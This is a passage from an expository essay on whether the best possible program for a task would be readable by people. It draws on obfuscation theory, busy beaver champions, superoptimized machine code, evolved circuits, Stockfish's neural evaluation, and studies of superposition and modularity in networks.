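The three rules are equally short, so the length of the shortest description does not determine how much a limited reader can learn. The best agent's code could have a short description and still be like the output of rule 30, in which case nobody will learn much by studying it. Or it could be like the output of rule 54, and then it may be extremely hard to read, but more study will keep revealing more structure.

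Nobody has measured the epiplexity of a best program. The definition also does not fit the task well, because it applies to a source of varied data and the best program's code is a single fixed string. If X is only one output of the cryptographic generator, the best model can contain the key, and X no longer looks random. To account for what a reader does not know, one would have to treat the code as one of many programs the reader considers possible.

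The measurements are also indirect. Finzi and colleagues can't search all programs, so they use neural networks as models and estimate epiplexity from how training progresses. Their simplest estimate is the area between the training loss curve and the final loss. It is typically several times higher than the estimate from their more rigorous method, although the two usually rank datasets similarly. They prove only that epiplexity can grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length, which is much slower than the growth they see in some natural data.

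How much there is to learn from a program also depends on what the reader already knows. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the measure to markets, notes that the epiplexity of simulated data can collapse once the reader has the simulator's code. Similarly, someone who knew the procedure that produced an agent might have much less to learn from its code.

### What the smallest circuit hides

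Cryptographers try to make programs unintelligible. An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but its code reveals as little as possible beyond that behavior. In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010) write that any programmer knows that "total unintelligibility is the natural state of computer programs". They mostly study circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates.

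One of their obfuscators replaces a circuit with the alphabetically first circuit of the same size that computes the same function. If two engineers design different circuits of equal size for one function, the obfuscator returns the same circuit for both, so nobody can tell from the result which design it started with. If it instead chose the alphabetically first of the smallest circuits for the function, the result would depend only on the function and would hide even the original's size.

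Suppose a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates must report whether exactly one of two inputs, a and b, is on. One engineer uses five gates to compute "a and not b, or b and not a". Another uses four to compute "a or b, but not both". The function needs at least four gates, so if each design were reduced to the fewest gates possible, both engineers would get back a four-gate circuit. Anyone could work out how that circuit operates, even without being able to tell which design it came from.

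Barak (2016), in *Hopes, fears, and software obfuscation*, describes a subroutine that takes an even number greater than 2 and searches for two primes that sum to it. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, two such primes always exist, so the smallest circuit with the same behaviour always answers "true". This circuit gives no hint that the original code searched for primes, but it is much easier to understand than that code.

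Selecting an agent program only by its score has a similar effect. This selection favors comments, variable names and divisions between modules only if they improve performance, so the best program may not show how any person would have designed it. Readers often rely on such clues, so losing them makes the program harder to understand. But Barak's example shows that a program can lose all trace of its design and still be simple.

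Finding the smallest circuit requires an impractical search. Barak describes a faster kind of obfuscator that other cryptographers proposed in 2013, but it produces enormous programs. The only implementation he knew of turned a circuit of 16 OR gates into 31 gigabytes of code. A program that has to be the best on fixed hardware could not use obfuscation that makes it so much larger.

For some functions, no obfuscator can hide the design. Barak and colleagues construct functions whose original source code anyone can recover from any program that computes them. The recovery takes time roughly proportional to the square of that program's running time. Someone who could only feed the program inputs and observe its outputs would learn almost nothing about the source. The proof assumes that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and the examples are contrived. But the result covers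 every program for these functions, including the smallest and the fastest, so optimisation alone could not make those programs unreadable.

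## What do the best known programs for small machines look like?

For a few very small machines and narrow tasks, searches have found programs that are the best possible, or better than any that people had written. People have since tried to work out how these programs operate.

### Champions that cannot be compressed

A Turing machine is a model computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one cell at a time. It is always in one of a few states, and a table gives its next action for each combination of state and symbol. In 1962 Tibor Radó proposed a contest among all Turing machines with the same number of states. Each machine starts on a tape full of 0s, and machines that never halt do not count. The winner, the busy beaver, is the machine that leaves the most 1s on the tape or, in another version, runs for the most steps.

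In the Busy Beaver contest, as with Wyeth's best agent, only the score matters. Aaronson's *The Busy Beaver Frontier* argues that the contest is worthwhile because it optimises for a goal that no ordinary programmer has, and so reveals kinds of programs that people would never think of writing.

Busy beavers are also a case where the best program really is incompressible. The blog post *Busy Beavers are (allmost) incompressible* gives a short proof, which measures machines by the length of their code instead of their number of states. Let B be the n-bit program that leaves the most 1s, and suppose that another program p prints the code of B. We can extend p so that it then simulates B and finally writes one more 1. The extended program beats B, so it must be longer than n bits. If the extra instructions take c bits, then even the shortest p has more than n − c bits, and

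$$K(B) \;>\; n - c$$

The exhaustive search that gives some best programs a short description fails here, because no general procedure can identify the programs that never halt.

The constant c has to include the length of a Turing machine simulator, so the theorem matters only for long programs. A five-state machine with the symbols 0 and 1 has ten table entries with 21 options each, or about 44 bits. That is too short for the theorem to settle whether the five-state champion has a pattern, but people can examine the machine itself.

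### How the five-state champion works

Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the champion by computer search in 1989. It halts after 47,176,870 steps, and this is its whole program:

| State | If the cell contains 0 | If the cell contains 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, go right, switch to B | write 1, go left, switch to C |
| B | write 1, go right, switch to C | write 1, go right, stay in B |
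| C | write 1, go right, switch to D | write 0, go left, switch to E |
| D | write 1, go left, switch to A | write 1, go left, stay in D |
| E | halt | write 0, go left, switch to A |

The table gives little hint of what the machine does over millions of steps, but its behaviour turns out to be quite orderly. It builds a block of 1s and enlarges it in rounds:

1. The machine crosses the block from right to left, cycling through states A, C and E, and turns every 111 into 001.
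2. If it reaches the end of the block in state E, it halts. If it is in state A or C, it turns back.
3. It goes right until it finds a gap of two 0s and fills it with 1s. Then it runs to the left end of the block, adds two more 1s there, and goes back for the next gap.
4. When no gaps remain, it adds three 1s at the right end and starts a new round.

Every three 1s in the block produce one gap, and every gap leads to two extra 1s, so three cells become five. If x is three less than the number of 1s that the machine crosses in a round, the next value of x is

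$$g(x) = \begin{cases} (5x+18)/3 & \text{if } x \text{ is a multiple of 3} \\ (5x+22)/3 & \text{if } x \text{ leaves remainder 1} \\ \text{halt} & \text{if } x \text{ leaves remainder 2} \end{cases}$$

Aaronson lists the values, starting from 0: 6, 16, 34, 64, 114, 196, 334, 564, 946, 1,584, 2,646, 4,416, 7,366 and 12,284. The last value leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, so the machine halts. The machine makes a separate trip for every gap, so a round that starts at x takes about 5x²/9 steps. The round that starts at 7,366 takes some 30 million steps, nearly two-thirds of the total.

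According to BusyBeaverWiki's *5-state busy beaver winner*, Marxen and Buntrock reported the machine in February 1990, and Michael Buro demonstrated its high-level rules that November. Explaining this 44-bit program therefore took about nine months. The program meets the standard for legibility, because the explanation divides its behaviour into parts and predicts the result.

People can follow every round of the calculation and still find no purpose or principle that explains why the machine runs for so long. If the remainders were random, x would have about a 1 in 200 chance of getting from 6 to 12,284 without leaving a remainder of 2 on the way. Because the contest includes millions of machines, the winner is likely to be one with a lucky sequence of remainders.

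### Proving that no other machine does better

In 1990 the computer scientist Allen Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove this machine was the winner. An online collaboration completed the proof in 2024, and *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes it. So for about 34 years people had a readable explanation of the best program without knowing it was the best.

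There are about 16.7 trillion possible tables. The proof skips tables that differ only in entries the machine never uses or in the names of the states, which leaves 181,385,789 machines. It shows that each one either halts within 47,176,870 steps or never halts. Programs called deciders settle most of these cases. A typical decider looks for a set of situations that includes the machine's starting point, contains no halting situation, and can't be left once the machine is in it. Finding such a set proves that the machine runs forever, without anyone having to understand what the machine is doing.

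The deciders failed on 13 machines, which needed individual proofs. One of them, Skelet #1, behaves chaotically for more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps before settling into an endless loop. Another, Skelet #17, contains a disguised version of Gray code, a way of counting in which only one digit changes at a time. It required its own paper and almost 7,000 lines of formal proof. These machines have the same number of states as the champion but were much harder to understand, so the best program was not the least intelligible one of its size.

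The collaboration wrote the proof in Coq, a program that checks every logical step. The proof has more than 27,000 lines, not counting about 10,000 for the individual machines, and Coq can check it in about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. Hundreds of people took part in discussions of the work.

People can understand what a six-state machine does and still not know whether it will ever stop. One example is Antihydra, which in effect starts with the number 8 and repeatedly replaces an even number x with 3x/2 and an odd one with (3x − 1)/2, giving 8, 12, 18, 27, 40 and so on. It halts if the odd numbers ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one.

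Blanchard and colleagues report that if odd and even numbers came up at random, the chance of Antihydra ever halting would be less than 1 in 10 to the power 224 million. They still expect a proof that it never halts to be extremely hard, because the problem resembles the Collatz conjecture. That unproven conjecture says that repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number x with 3x + 1 always leads to 1 eventually. Antihydra's next number is easy to calculate, so the difficulty comes from the arithmetic and not from a tangled program.

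Aaronson notes that most of the strong contenders of the previous 30 years also apply rules like the one in the Collatz conjecture. This suggests that selecting for running time favours programs that repeat a simple calculation whose outcome is hard to foresee. Selecting for other goals could favour very different programs.

### The sign of a number in four instructions

The busy beaver contest limits only the size of the program, not its time or memory, and Turing machines are much simpler than real processors. *Superoptimizer* (Massalin, 1987) describes a program that takes working machine code for a commercial chip and looks for the shortest code that does the same job. It tries each instruction from a chosen set, then every sequence of two, and so on. It runs each candidate on a few inputs chosen to expose mistakes quickly, which lets it test 50,000 programs a second. Massalin checked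 the programs that passed by hand.

One task for Massalin's superoptimizer was the sign function, which returns −1 for a negative number, 0 for zero and 1 for a positive number. A compiler for the Motorola 68020 processor produced nine instructions, and Massalin thought clever programmers could do it in six. Programmers would normally compare the number with zero and jump to a different instruction depending on the result. The superoptimizer found a version with four instructions and no jumps.

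The number x starts in a register (a small storage location in the processor) called d0, and the answer ends up in d1, which can contain anything at first. The code also uses the carry, a single bit that records whether the last addition or subtraction went beyond 32 bits. Here is what happens for three values of x:

| Instruction | x = −5 | x = 0 | x = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add d0 to itself | carry is 1 | carry is 0 | carry is 0 |
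| Subtract d1 and the carry from d1 | d1 is −1 | d1 is 0 | d1 is 0 |
| Subtract d0 and the carry from 0, and put the result in d0 | carry is 1 | carry is 0 | carry is 1 |
| Add d1 and the carry to d1 | d1 is −1 | d1 is 0 | d1 is 1 |

In the processor's binary notation, the first bit of a negative number is 1, and doubling the number pushes that bit into the carry. The second instruction cancels whatever was in d1 and leaves minus the carry, which is −1 if x was negative and 0 otherwise. The third instruction is needed only because it sets the carry to 1 unless x was 0. The last one doubles d1 and adds the carry, which gives −2 + 1 for a negative x, 0 + 0 for zero and 0 + 1 for a positive x.

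The code even works for the most negative number, −2³¹. Doubling it leaves 0 in d0, but the carry is still 1 when the third instruction runs, and subtracting that 1 from 0 sets the carry again. Massalin's tests for this function covered only numbers from −1,024 to 1,024, so someone had to understand the code to be sure it worked for −2³¹.

Cox (2008), in *Superoptimizer*, likewise notes that the tests cannot guarantee a match but that a person can check the results analytically. He gives Massalin's version for Intel processors, which needs only three instructions because one copies a number's sign directly into another register. The other two use the same trick with the carry.

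Massalin calls the logic "really convoluted", yet explains it in a paragraph. Another result converts a two-digit decimal number into binary. The digits H and L occupy four bits each, so the processor reads them as 16H + L when the correct value is 10H + L. The code isolates the first digit, shifts it to get 2H, and subtracts that three times. This gives 16H + L − 6H = 10H + L, which explains six instructions that look arbitrary. For 47, the processor starts with 71 and subtracts 8 three times.

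Massalin also found that the same short sequences recurred in different results. For example, the first two instructions of the sign function also appear in the code for absolute values. Massalin hoped to compile a list of such sequences for programmers to combine. In this case, a search for the shortest code revealed new parts that people could name and reuse, even though the search did not reward legibility.

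The method does not work for large programs, because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. Massalin's longest direct searches used only part of the processor's instruction set and reached 12 instructions after several hours. A similar tool from GNU, the free software project, usually reaches about five. Its longest result had seven instructions and took several weeks to find.

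### A circuit that depends on its chip

The superoptimizer relies on side effects documented in the processor's manual, but a search on physical hardware can also exploit undocumented effects. Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes a 1996 experiment with a reconfigurable chip, whose components and connections depend on bits that a computer writes into its memory. Thompson wanted a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by giving a steady low voltage for one and a steady high voltage for the other.

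The circuit could use a 10-by-10 square of cells in one corner of the chip, configured by 1,800 bits. It had no clock, and each cell passed a signal on within five billionths of a second, whereas one cycle of the slower tone lasted a thousandth of a second. Many people thought the task was impossible.

Thompson started with 50 random configurations and tested each one on the real chip. Each round, the computer kept the best configuration and produced the other 49 by recombining and randomly altering good ones. After about 4,100 rounds, the best circuit appeared to work perfectly. The experiment continued to round 5,000 and took two to three weeks in total.

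To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held the outputs of as many as he could constant without harming the circuit's performance. Only 32 cells remained. Some of them had no connected path through which they could affect the circuit's output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson held them constant. He suggested that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic effects.

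The circuit was also sensitive to its surroundings. It worked across the 10 °C range of temperatures during the experiment, but began to make mistakes when Thompson heated the chip with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening. When he moved the configuration to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another configuration from the final population scored within 0.1% of perfect there, and 100 more rounds restored perfect performance. The original circuit worked less well on a second chip of the same model.

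Later analysis explained much of the circuit but not its central mechanism. The circuit has three sections. The first oscillates after each pulse of the input, and the other two turn the start of that oscillation into a steady output. The apparently disconnected cells lie next to the wires between the sections, where they affect the timing of the signals.

It is unclear how the first section measures the length of a pulse. All detectable activity in the circuit stops within 20 billionths of a second after a pulse begins. The pulse lasts thousands of times longer than that, yet the circuit gives the right answer almost immediately after it ends. Researchers measured the circuit's power use, probed its internal signals and built a detector for very brief ones, but found nothing that could be keeping time. Neither a computer simulation nor a copy made from separate chips reproduced the behaviour.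 The researchers guessed that a small electric charge slowly builds up or drains away somewhere in the chip.

They could still judge whether the circuit would stay reliable. Every pulse resets it to the same logical state, so it is very unlikely to start behaving differently after running for a long time.

Thompson's circuit shows that selecting only for performance can produce a design that people don't fully understand, even with 32 working parts. But the unexplained part was a property of the silicon that studying the 1,800 bits could not reveal. In Russell and Subramanian's definition of the best program, the architecture is an exact interpreter, so stray charges cannot affect the result. The experiment therefore supports Wyeth's claim only if "fixed hardware" means the physical object with all its quirks. No one showed that the circuit was the best, either. Thompson thought it used much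 less silicon than a human designer would need, but he accepted that a brilliant designer might prove him wrong.

### A neural network replaces chess knowledge

Stockfish, a leading open-source chess engine, searches through possible moves and scores the positions it reaches. For many years it calculated these scores with a formula based on chess concepts, which experts wrote by hand and adjusted through large numbers of test games. The project later added a neural network that calculates the score from basic inputs such as the positions of the pieces.

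The old evaluation is about 250 Elo points weaker than the network, according to the project's documentation, as quoted in *SF wiki exploration*, a post on the chess site Lichess. Elo is a rating scale for players, and a 250-point gap means the weaker side can expect to score about 19%. The figure compares the network with the best formula people had managed to write, not the best readable formula possible, so it doesn't measure how much playing strength is lost in general by making a program readable.

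For five releases Stockfish contained both evaluations. The developers eventually used the old one only for positions where one side was so far ahead in material that speed mattered more than accuracy. NextChessMove's *Remove classical evaluation* reproduces the note that accompanied the old evaluation's removal. By then it made up roughly a quarter of Stockfish's code but added only about 2 Elo points. The developers thought it was probably the best of its kind, but removed it because the small benefit no longer justified the work of maintaining it.

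The documentation dates the removal of the handwritten evaluation to August 2023, although *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux* (2023) lists a development build from 11 July with the change. Stockfish 16.1 was the first official release without the handwritten evaluation. It also introduced a second neural network for quickly evaluating easy positions, the last task for which Stockfish had still used the readable formula.

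The search that uses the network stayed readable. Both evaluations supply scores to alpha-beta search, a standard method that looks ahead move by move and skips lines of play that cannot change the decision. A programmer can explain why the engine examines one line and ignores another, but the score at the end of the line comes from a large set of trained numbers. Stockfish therefore has the same mixed design as Russell and Subramanian's mail sorter. The trained numbers may still encode ideas that chess players would recognise, as researchers have found in AlphaZero.

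### Why small champions may be unusually readable

A search can cover every program only when programs are very short, and short programs are also the easiest for people to study. The five-state busy beaver champion has about 44 bits and the four-instruction sign function has 64, while an 8-megabyte chess computer has 67 million bits of program memory. Thompson's search tested at most 250,000 of about 10⁵⁴² possible configurations, so it could easily have missed a better circuit. Stockfish's developers are still improving their networks. Only the busy beavers with up to five states and Massalin's programs, within their restricted instruction sets, have a strong claim to be the best possible.

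The list of record holders among six-state busy beavers has a further bias, because it can contain only machines that people or their software can partly understand. The current record holder runs for more steps than a tower of twos (2 to the power 2 to the power 2, and so on) whose height is itself the value of a tower of 65,536 twos. No computer could run it to the end, so people know that it halts only because its behaviour follows rules that let them skip ahead. If another six-state machine ran even longer without following any such rules, nobody could tell it apart from a machine that never halts, so it could not be recognised as a record holder.

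The tasks are narrow too. A busy beaver receives no input, the sign function has three possible answers, and Thompson's circuit distinguishes two tones. None of these programs has to store facts about a complicated world, whereas Wyeth expects the noise in the best agent to come largely from tightly packed knowledge. Stockfish's network is the only example here with a lot of learned knowledge, and it outperformed the readable alternative.

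## Which limits tangle a system's parts, and which keep them separate?

A machine can run short of memory, time, energy or wiring, and a neural network can run short of neurons. Depending on which is scarce, the best design may have neatly divided parts or parts that overlap so much that people struggle to read them separately. Researchers have studied this mainly in small networks, where they can calculate the best design or compare many versions of it.

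### Two features in one neuron

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a curve in an image or a mention of a particular person in a text. If every neuron represented only one feature, people could read a network neuron by neuron. In large language models, few neurons do. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* how a shortage of neurons can cause this through superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting features share them.

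Their toy networks compress n features into m neurons, where m is smaller than n, and then try to recover the features:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

Here x lists the values of the features, h lists the activity of the neurons, and x′ is the reconstruction. W is a grid of weights with one column per feature, b is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the loss

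$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

where I is the importance of each feature. The features are sparse, which means that each is absent (has the value 0) most of the time. Real features are often like this, since few words in a text refer to any particular person.

Suppose there are two equally important features and only one neuron. Each feature independently has the value 1 with probability 0.05 and is otherwise 0. One design gives the first feature a weight of 1 and the second a weight of −1, with no constants:

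| Features present | Probability | Neuron's activity | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.9025 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| first only | 0.0475 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 |
| second only | 0.0475 | −1 | 0 and 1 | 0 |
| both | 0.0025 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 2 |

The expected error is 0.0025 × 2 = 0.005. If the neuron represented only the first feature, the network would miss the second one 5% of the time, and the expected error would be about 0.05, ten times as much. Without ReLU, the network would output −1 for the absent feature whenever the other was present, and the expected error would rise to 0.1.

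Sharing a neuron between two features is better than dropping one only if the features are rare enough. If each is present with probability p, sharing gives an error of 2p², while dropping one feature and always guessing its average gives an error of p(1 − p), so sharing is better when p is below one third. With p at 0.05, sharing is best when the second feature is between 1/18 and 18 times as important as the first. Below that range, it is better to drop the second feature, and above it, to give that feature the whole neuron. Elhage and colleagues found the same three outcomes in trained networks, with abrupt switches between them.

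So a neuron that responds to two unrelated things can be the better design, but the network's features are still separable. With more neurons, each feature corresponds to a direction, which is a pattern of activity across them. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store five features in two neurons. When the features were always present, the networks represented only the two most important. When features were absent 80% of the time, the networks represented four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, they represented all five, with directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. A person who knew those directions could read the features, even though the individual neurons would be confusing.

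Elhage and colleagues conjecture that real networks noisily simulate much larger ones in which every feature has its own neuron. They also say it is very unclear which of their results carry over to real networks.

### How to divide too few neurons

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, worked out how the best network shares its neurons. They define the capacity that a network gives to feature i as

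$$C_i = \frac{(W_i \cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

W_i is the direction for feature i, and the denominator adds up its overlap with every feature, including itself. A feature that overlaps with no other has a capacity of 1. In the example above, each feature has a capacity of 1/2. The capacities can't add up to more than the number of neurons.

The best network divides capacity so that a little extra would reduce the loss by the same amount for every feature. The exceptions are features so important that they reach the maximum capacity of 1 first, and features so unimportant that they get none.

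Scherlis and colleagues solved this exactly for a network that estimates a weighted sum of the squares of its inputs. The solution depends on the kurtosis k, which is high for features that are usually near zero and occasionally large. If k is more than 3,

$$C_i = \frac{k-1}{k-3}\,\frac{v_i}{\lambda} - \frac{2}{k-3}$$

except that the capacity can't go below 0 or above 1. Here v is the importance of the feature, and λ takes whatever value makes the capacities add up to the number of neurons. Suppose each feature is absent 95% of the time and otherwise takes one of two opposite values with equal probability, which makes k equal to 20. If two neurons must represent four features with importances of 1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.02, then λ is about 0.54 and the capacities are 1, 0.71, 0.29 and 0. The most important feature shares with no other, the next two share, and the network ignores the last. If k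 is 3 or less, features never share.

In this example, the best network represents the most important features most clearly. But Elhage and colleagues found that even the most important features share dimensions once all features are rare enough. Training also affects superposition. In the toy networks of *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), the amount of it changed with weight decay, a training setting that penalises large weights.

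A network also has to compute with its features, which takes many more neurons than storing them. Storing m features can take as few as log m neurons. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved that for a broad class of problems, computing m features in superposition takes at least on the order of √(m log m) neurons and m log m parameters (the network's adjustable numbers). They also constructed networks that nearly match these minimums. For a million features, ignoring constant factors, storage can take about 20 neurons, while computation takes about 4,500 neurons and 20 million parameters.

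By comparison, a tidy network that computes a million facts of the form "A and B are both present", each with its own neuron, needs a million neurons but only two incoming connections per neuron. If there are up to a million features to choose from, recording where each connection comes from takes about 20 bits, so the two million connections take about 40 million bits. The tidy network therefore needs far more neurons but roughly the same amount of memory.

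A computer has a fixed amount of memory but no fixed number of neurons, so the best program for it doesn't have to use as few neurons as possible. This weakens the link between superposition and Wyeth's claim. The best program may still limit its neurons if the processor runs a small, dense network faster than a large, sparse one.

### When connections are expensive

Biologists have long asked why brains and other living networks tend to be modular, meaning they have densely connected clusters with few connections between them. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) tested whether modules are a by-product of limiting connections. They evolved simulated networks that received input from an artificial retina with four pixels on the left and four on the right. Certain patterns on each side counted as objects, and the networks had to determine whether both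 sides contained one.

In half of the runs, only performance determined which networks reproduced. In the other half, cheap wiring also counted, though less than performance. The cost of the wiring was the sum of the squared lengths of all connections. Each condition had 50 runs of 25,000 generations. The researchers then took networks that had reached a perfect score and changed the task to reporting an object on either side, and also tried the same change in reverse:

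| | Performance only | Performance and cheap wiring |
|---|---|---|
| Median score | 98% | 100% |
| Modularity score | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with separate modules for left and right | 0% | 56% |
| Generations to adapt from "both" to "either" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either" to "both" | 222.5 | 12 |

The modularity score compares the number of connections inside modules with the number expected in a random network. It also rose when the researchers penalized the number of connections instead of their length, and when they shuffled the positions of the inputs. Penalizing connections made networks more modular even on a task with no natural parts, reporting whether any four pixels were on, though less so than on the original task. In similar simulations, Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (*The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, 2015) found that the penalty also produced hierarchy.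 Without it, networks did not become hierarchical even when the task was.

Clune and colleagues also searched for the best-scoring network at every combination of modularity and total wiring. They found perfect networks throughout the range, so selection for performance alone would not favor modules. But the perfect networks with the least wiring were modular. The effect on the best program therefore depends on whether connections use up resources it could put to better use.

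The higher scores of the modular networks show that evolution found good networks more easily when wiring was penalized, not that modular designs are best. Clune and colleagues mention a common view that the best non-modular design usually beats the best modular one. The retina task can't test this view, because both kinds of network can get a perfect score.

### When activity is expensive

Neurons in the brain use energy when they fire, and they can't fire at a negative rate. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, argued that these two limits together lead each neuron to specialise in a single factor, an aspect of the world that varies independently of the others.

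Suppose two factors, e₁ and e₂, each vary evenly between −1 and 1, and two neurons must represent them. If each neuron follows one factor, it needs a baseline of 1 to avoid going negative. If the neurons instead follow the mixtures 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂ and 0.6e₁ + 0.8e₂, they carry the same information, but each mixture can fall to −1.4, so each neuron needs a baseline of 1.4. If energy is the average of the squared activity, the specialised neurons use about 2.67 units in total and the mixed ones about 4.59.

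Whittington and colleagues studied linear codes, in which each neuron's activity is a weighted sum of the factors plus a baseline. They proved that the linear codes that use the least energy always have specialised neurons. One proof holds the total variation in activity fixed. Another requires the neurons to predict data in which the factors are already mixed, and assumes certain conditions on the mixing and on the size of the weights used to read the neurons.

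The published version of the second theorem left out the assumption that the code is linear, and without it the theorem is false. In their correction, Whittington and colleagues give a counterexample with four neurons and two factors. The neurons form two pairs, and each pair represents the positive and negative parts of a different mixture of the factors. No neuron needs a baseline, because each is silent when its part is absent. This code uses 2/3 of a unit of energy, half as much as the best linear code.

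They also prove that no code can do better under the same conditions. But the energy is also 2/3 if the two pairs represent the factors themselves instead of mixtures. So in this example the energy limit favours neither mixed nor specialised neurons once the code can be nonlinear.

The evidence for nonlinear networks is experimental. Whittington and colleagues trained networks on data with six independent factors. In networks with one hidden layer, neurons specialised only when activity could not be negative and training penalised both activity and weights. Removing any one of these limits made neurons mix the factors. In deeper networks with nonlinear data, the early layers stayed mixed and the later ones separated the factors.

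The factors must also be independent. In a simulated navigation task where objects moved between locations, the model developed one group of cells for the animal's position and another for its position relative to objects. When the objects always stayed in the same places, position and objects were no longer independent, and the position cells became distorted around the objects. The most efficient network may therefore mix factors that are not independent in its environment.

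### Goals that change

Kashtan and Alon, in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005), found another way for modules to evolve. They noted that simulated evolution, unlike evolution in nature, usually produces networks that are far from modular. In their own simulations, they kept changing the goal, but each new goal combined the same sub-problems in a different way, as when the retina task switches between "both sides" and "either side".

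The networks developed a module for each sub-problem, and when the goal changed, evolution quickly rewired the connections between modules. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, a later study of whether bacteria show the same pattern, reports that simulations with a constant goal usually produce non-modular networks. Even a network that starts out modular soon gains connections that raise its performance and make its modules less distinct.

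This supports Wyeth, who defines the best agent as the one that scores highest on a fixed measure. If selection on a fixed goal breaks down modules because the extra connections improve performance, then a modular design was not the best one for that goal.

Kashtan and Alon suggest that changing goals guide the population to a region where good solutions for each goal lie close together, and that this region seems to contain modular networks. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) later studied the effect in a model simple enough to solve exactly. The model also helps explain why evolution can be much faster under such changing goals than under a constant one.

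Changing targets alone are not enough to make a system modular. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* simulated a contest between hosts and parasites in which targets alternated. Modularity did not increase under any settings tested, even when only half of the genes had to respond to the changing target.

In these simulations, evolution changes the network after each change of goal, but the most intelligent agent is a single program that must cope with many environments without a designer changing it in between. A rival explanation in *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* fits this case better. One set of genes must produce a new pattern of activity under new conditions while still producing the old pattern under the old conditions. Modules stop the two patterns from interfering with each other, which helps even if the goal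 does not keep changing. *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* found that selecting for a second pattern increased modularity more in networks with fewer connections, so a shortage of connections may strengthen this effect.

### The same skull, drawn two ways

How people search for a network can also affect whether its parts are tangled. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns the pixel's colour. The picture therefore shows everything the network can do, and each neuron's activity can also be drawn as a picture.

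The first skull came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Users looked at 15 pictures at a time and picked the ones they liked as parents. The software then made random changes to the networks that generated those pictures and occasionally added neurons. Users had no set target, so a skull could appear without anyone aiming for one.

For the second skull, Kumar and colleagues rearranged the Picbreeder network into regular layers without changing what it computed. They then replaced its weights with random ones and trained it to copy the picture using stochastic gradient descent, the standard method for neural networks, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

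The two pictures look identical, but the networks produce them differently. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes, nose and mouth. Changing a single weight can open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the copy, none of the 12 layers before the output is symmetric, most neurons produce pictures that look like irregular patchwork, and changing a weight distorts the skull. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) describes the same contrast for a Picbreeder butterfly.

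Kumar and colleagues call the copy's structure a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network draws the two sides of the skull separately when it could use one mechanism for both. It is also entangled, because things that should vary independently affect each other. They compare it to "spaghetti code" full of duplicated logic and special cases.

They think the order of discovery explains the difference. Picbreeder's users found symmetry between about the 20th and 36th steps of the skull's ancestry, long before it looked like a skull, and later changes built on it. In training, the finished picture was the target from the start. An earlier experiment by Woolley and Stanley suggests that the fixed target matters more than the training method. When they used Picbreeder's own evolutionary algorithm to reproduce specific pictures, without people making the selections,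 the resulting networks had more neurons and connections than the originals.

The two skull networks run on the same hardware and tie on any score that depends only on the picture. The tangle in this case reflects how the network was found, not what the task required. The tangle in large trained networks might likewise come from training, in which case it is weak evidence about the best possible program. Training also failed to reproduce the skull in the Picbreeder network's original, smaller layout, even though the tidy version fits there. Training could still have missed a tangled solution of that size.

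### Is the search really to blame?

Kumar and colleagues tested whether the copy might be just as orderly as the original when viewed differently, for example along directions across many neurons. They examined the main directions in the network's activity and changed its weights in random directions. The Picbreeder skull still changed in meaningful ways, while the copy still fell apart.

Another objection is that training on one picture gives a network little reason to learn a general rule, and that more data might lead it to merge its duplicated mechanisms. Kumar and colleagues consider this possibility. They report that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but gave the wrong total for the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 got both right, but it may have learned a single procedure for adding or just had separate procedures that covered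 more cases. If more training does merge mechanisms, today's tangled networks are even weaker evidence about the optimum.

The choice of pictures also favours the tidy networks. Every picture in the comparison came from Picbreeder, so a tidy network that could draw it was certain to exist. People had also guided the search, and people tend to like symmetry. The skull shows that a good tidy network can exist, but it doesn't show that one usually does, because nobody can guarantee one for tasks such as translating text or running a company.

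The two skulls tie because both are practically perfect. On a task too hard for any network of a given size to do perfectly, a small advantage from sharing could decide which network does best, as it does in the two-feature example. Kumar and colleagues suggest that superposition is probably a consequence of fractured and entangled structure, but in that example the shared neuron has a lower error than one devoted to a single feature, so a better search would not separate the two features. Large networks could contain both this kind of tangle and the kind a better search would remove, and the skull experiment doesn't show how much of each there is.

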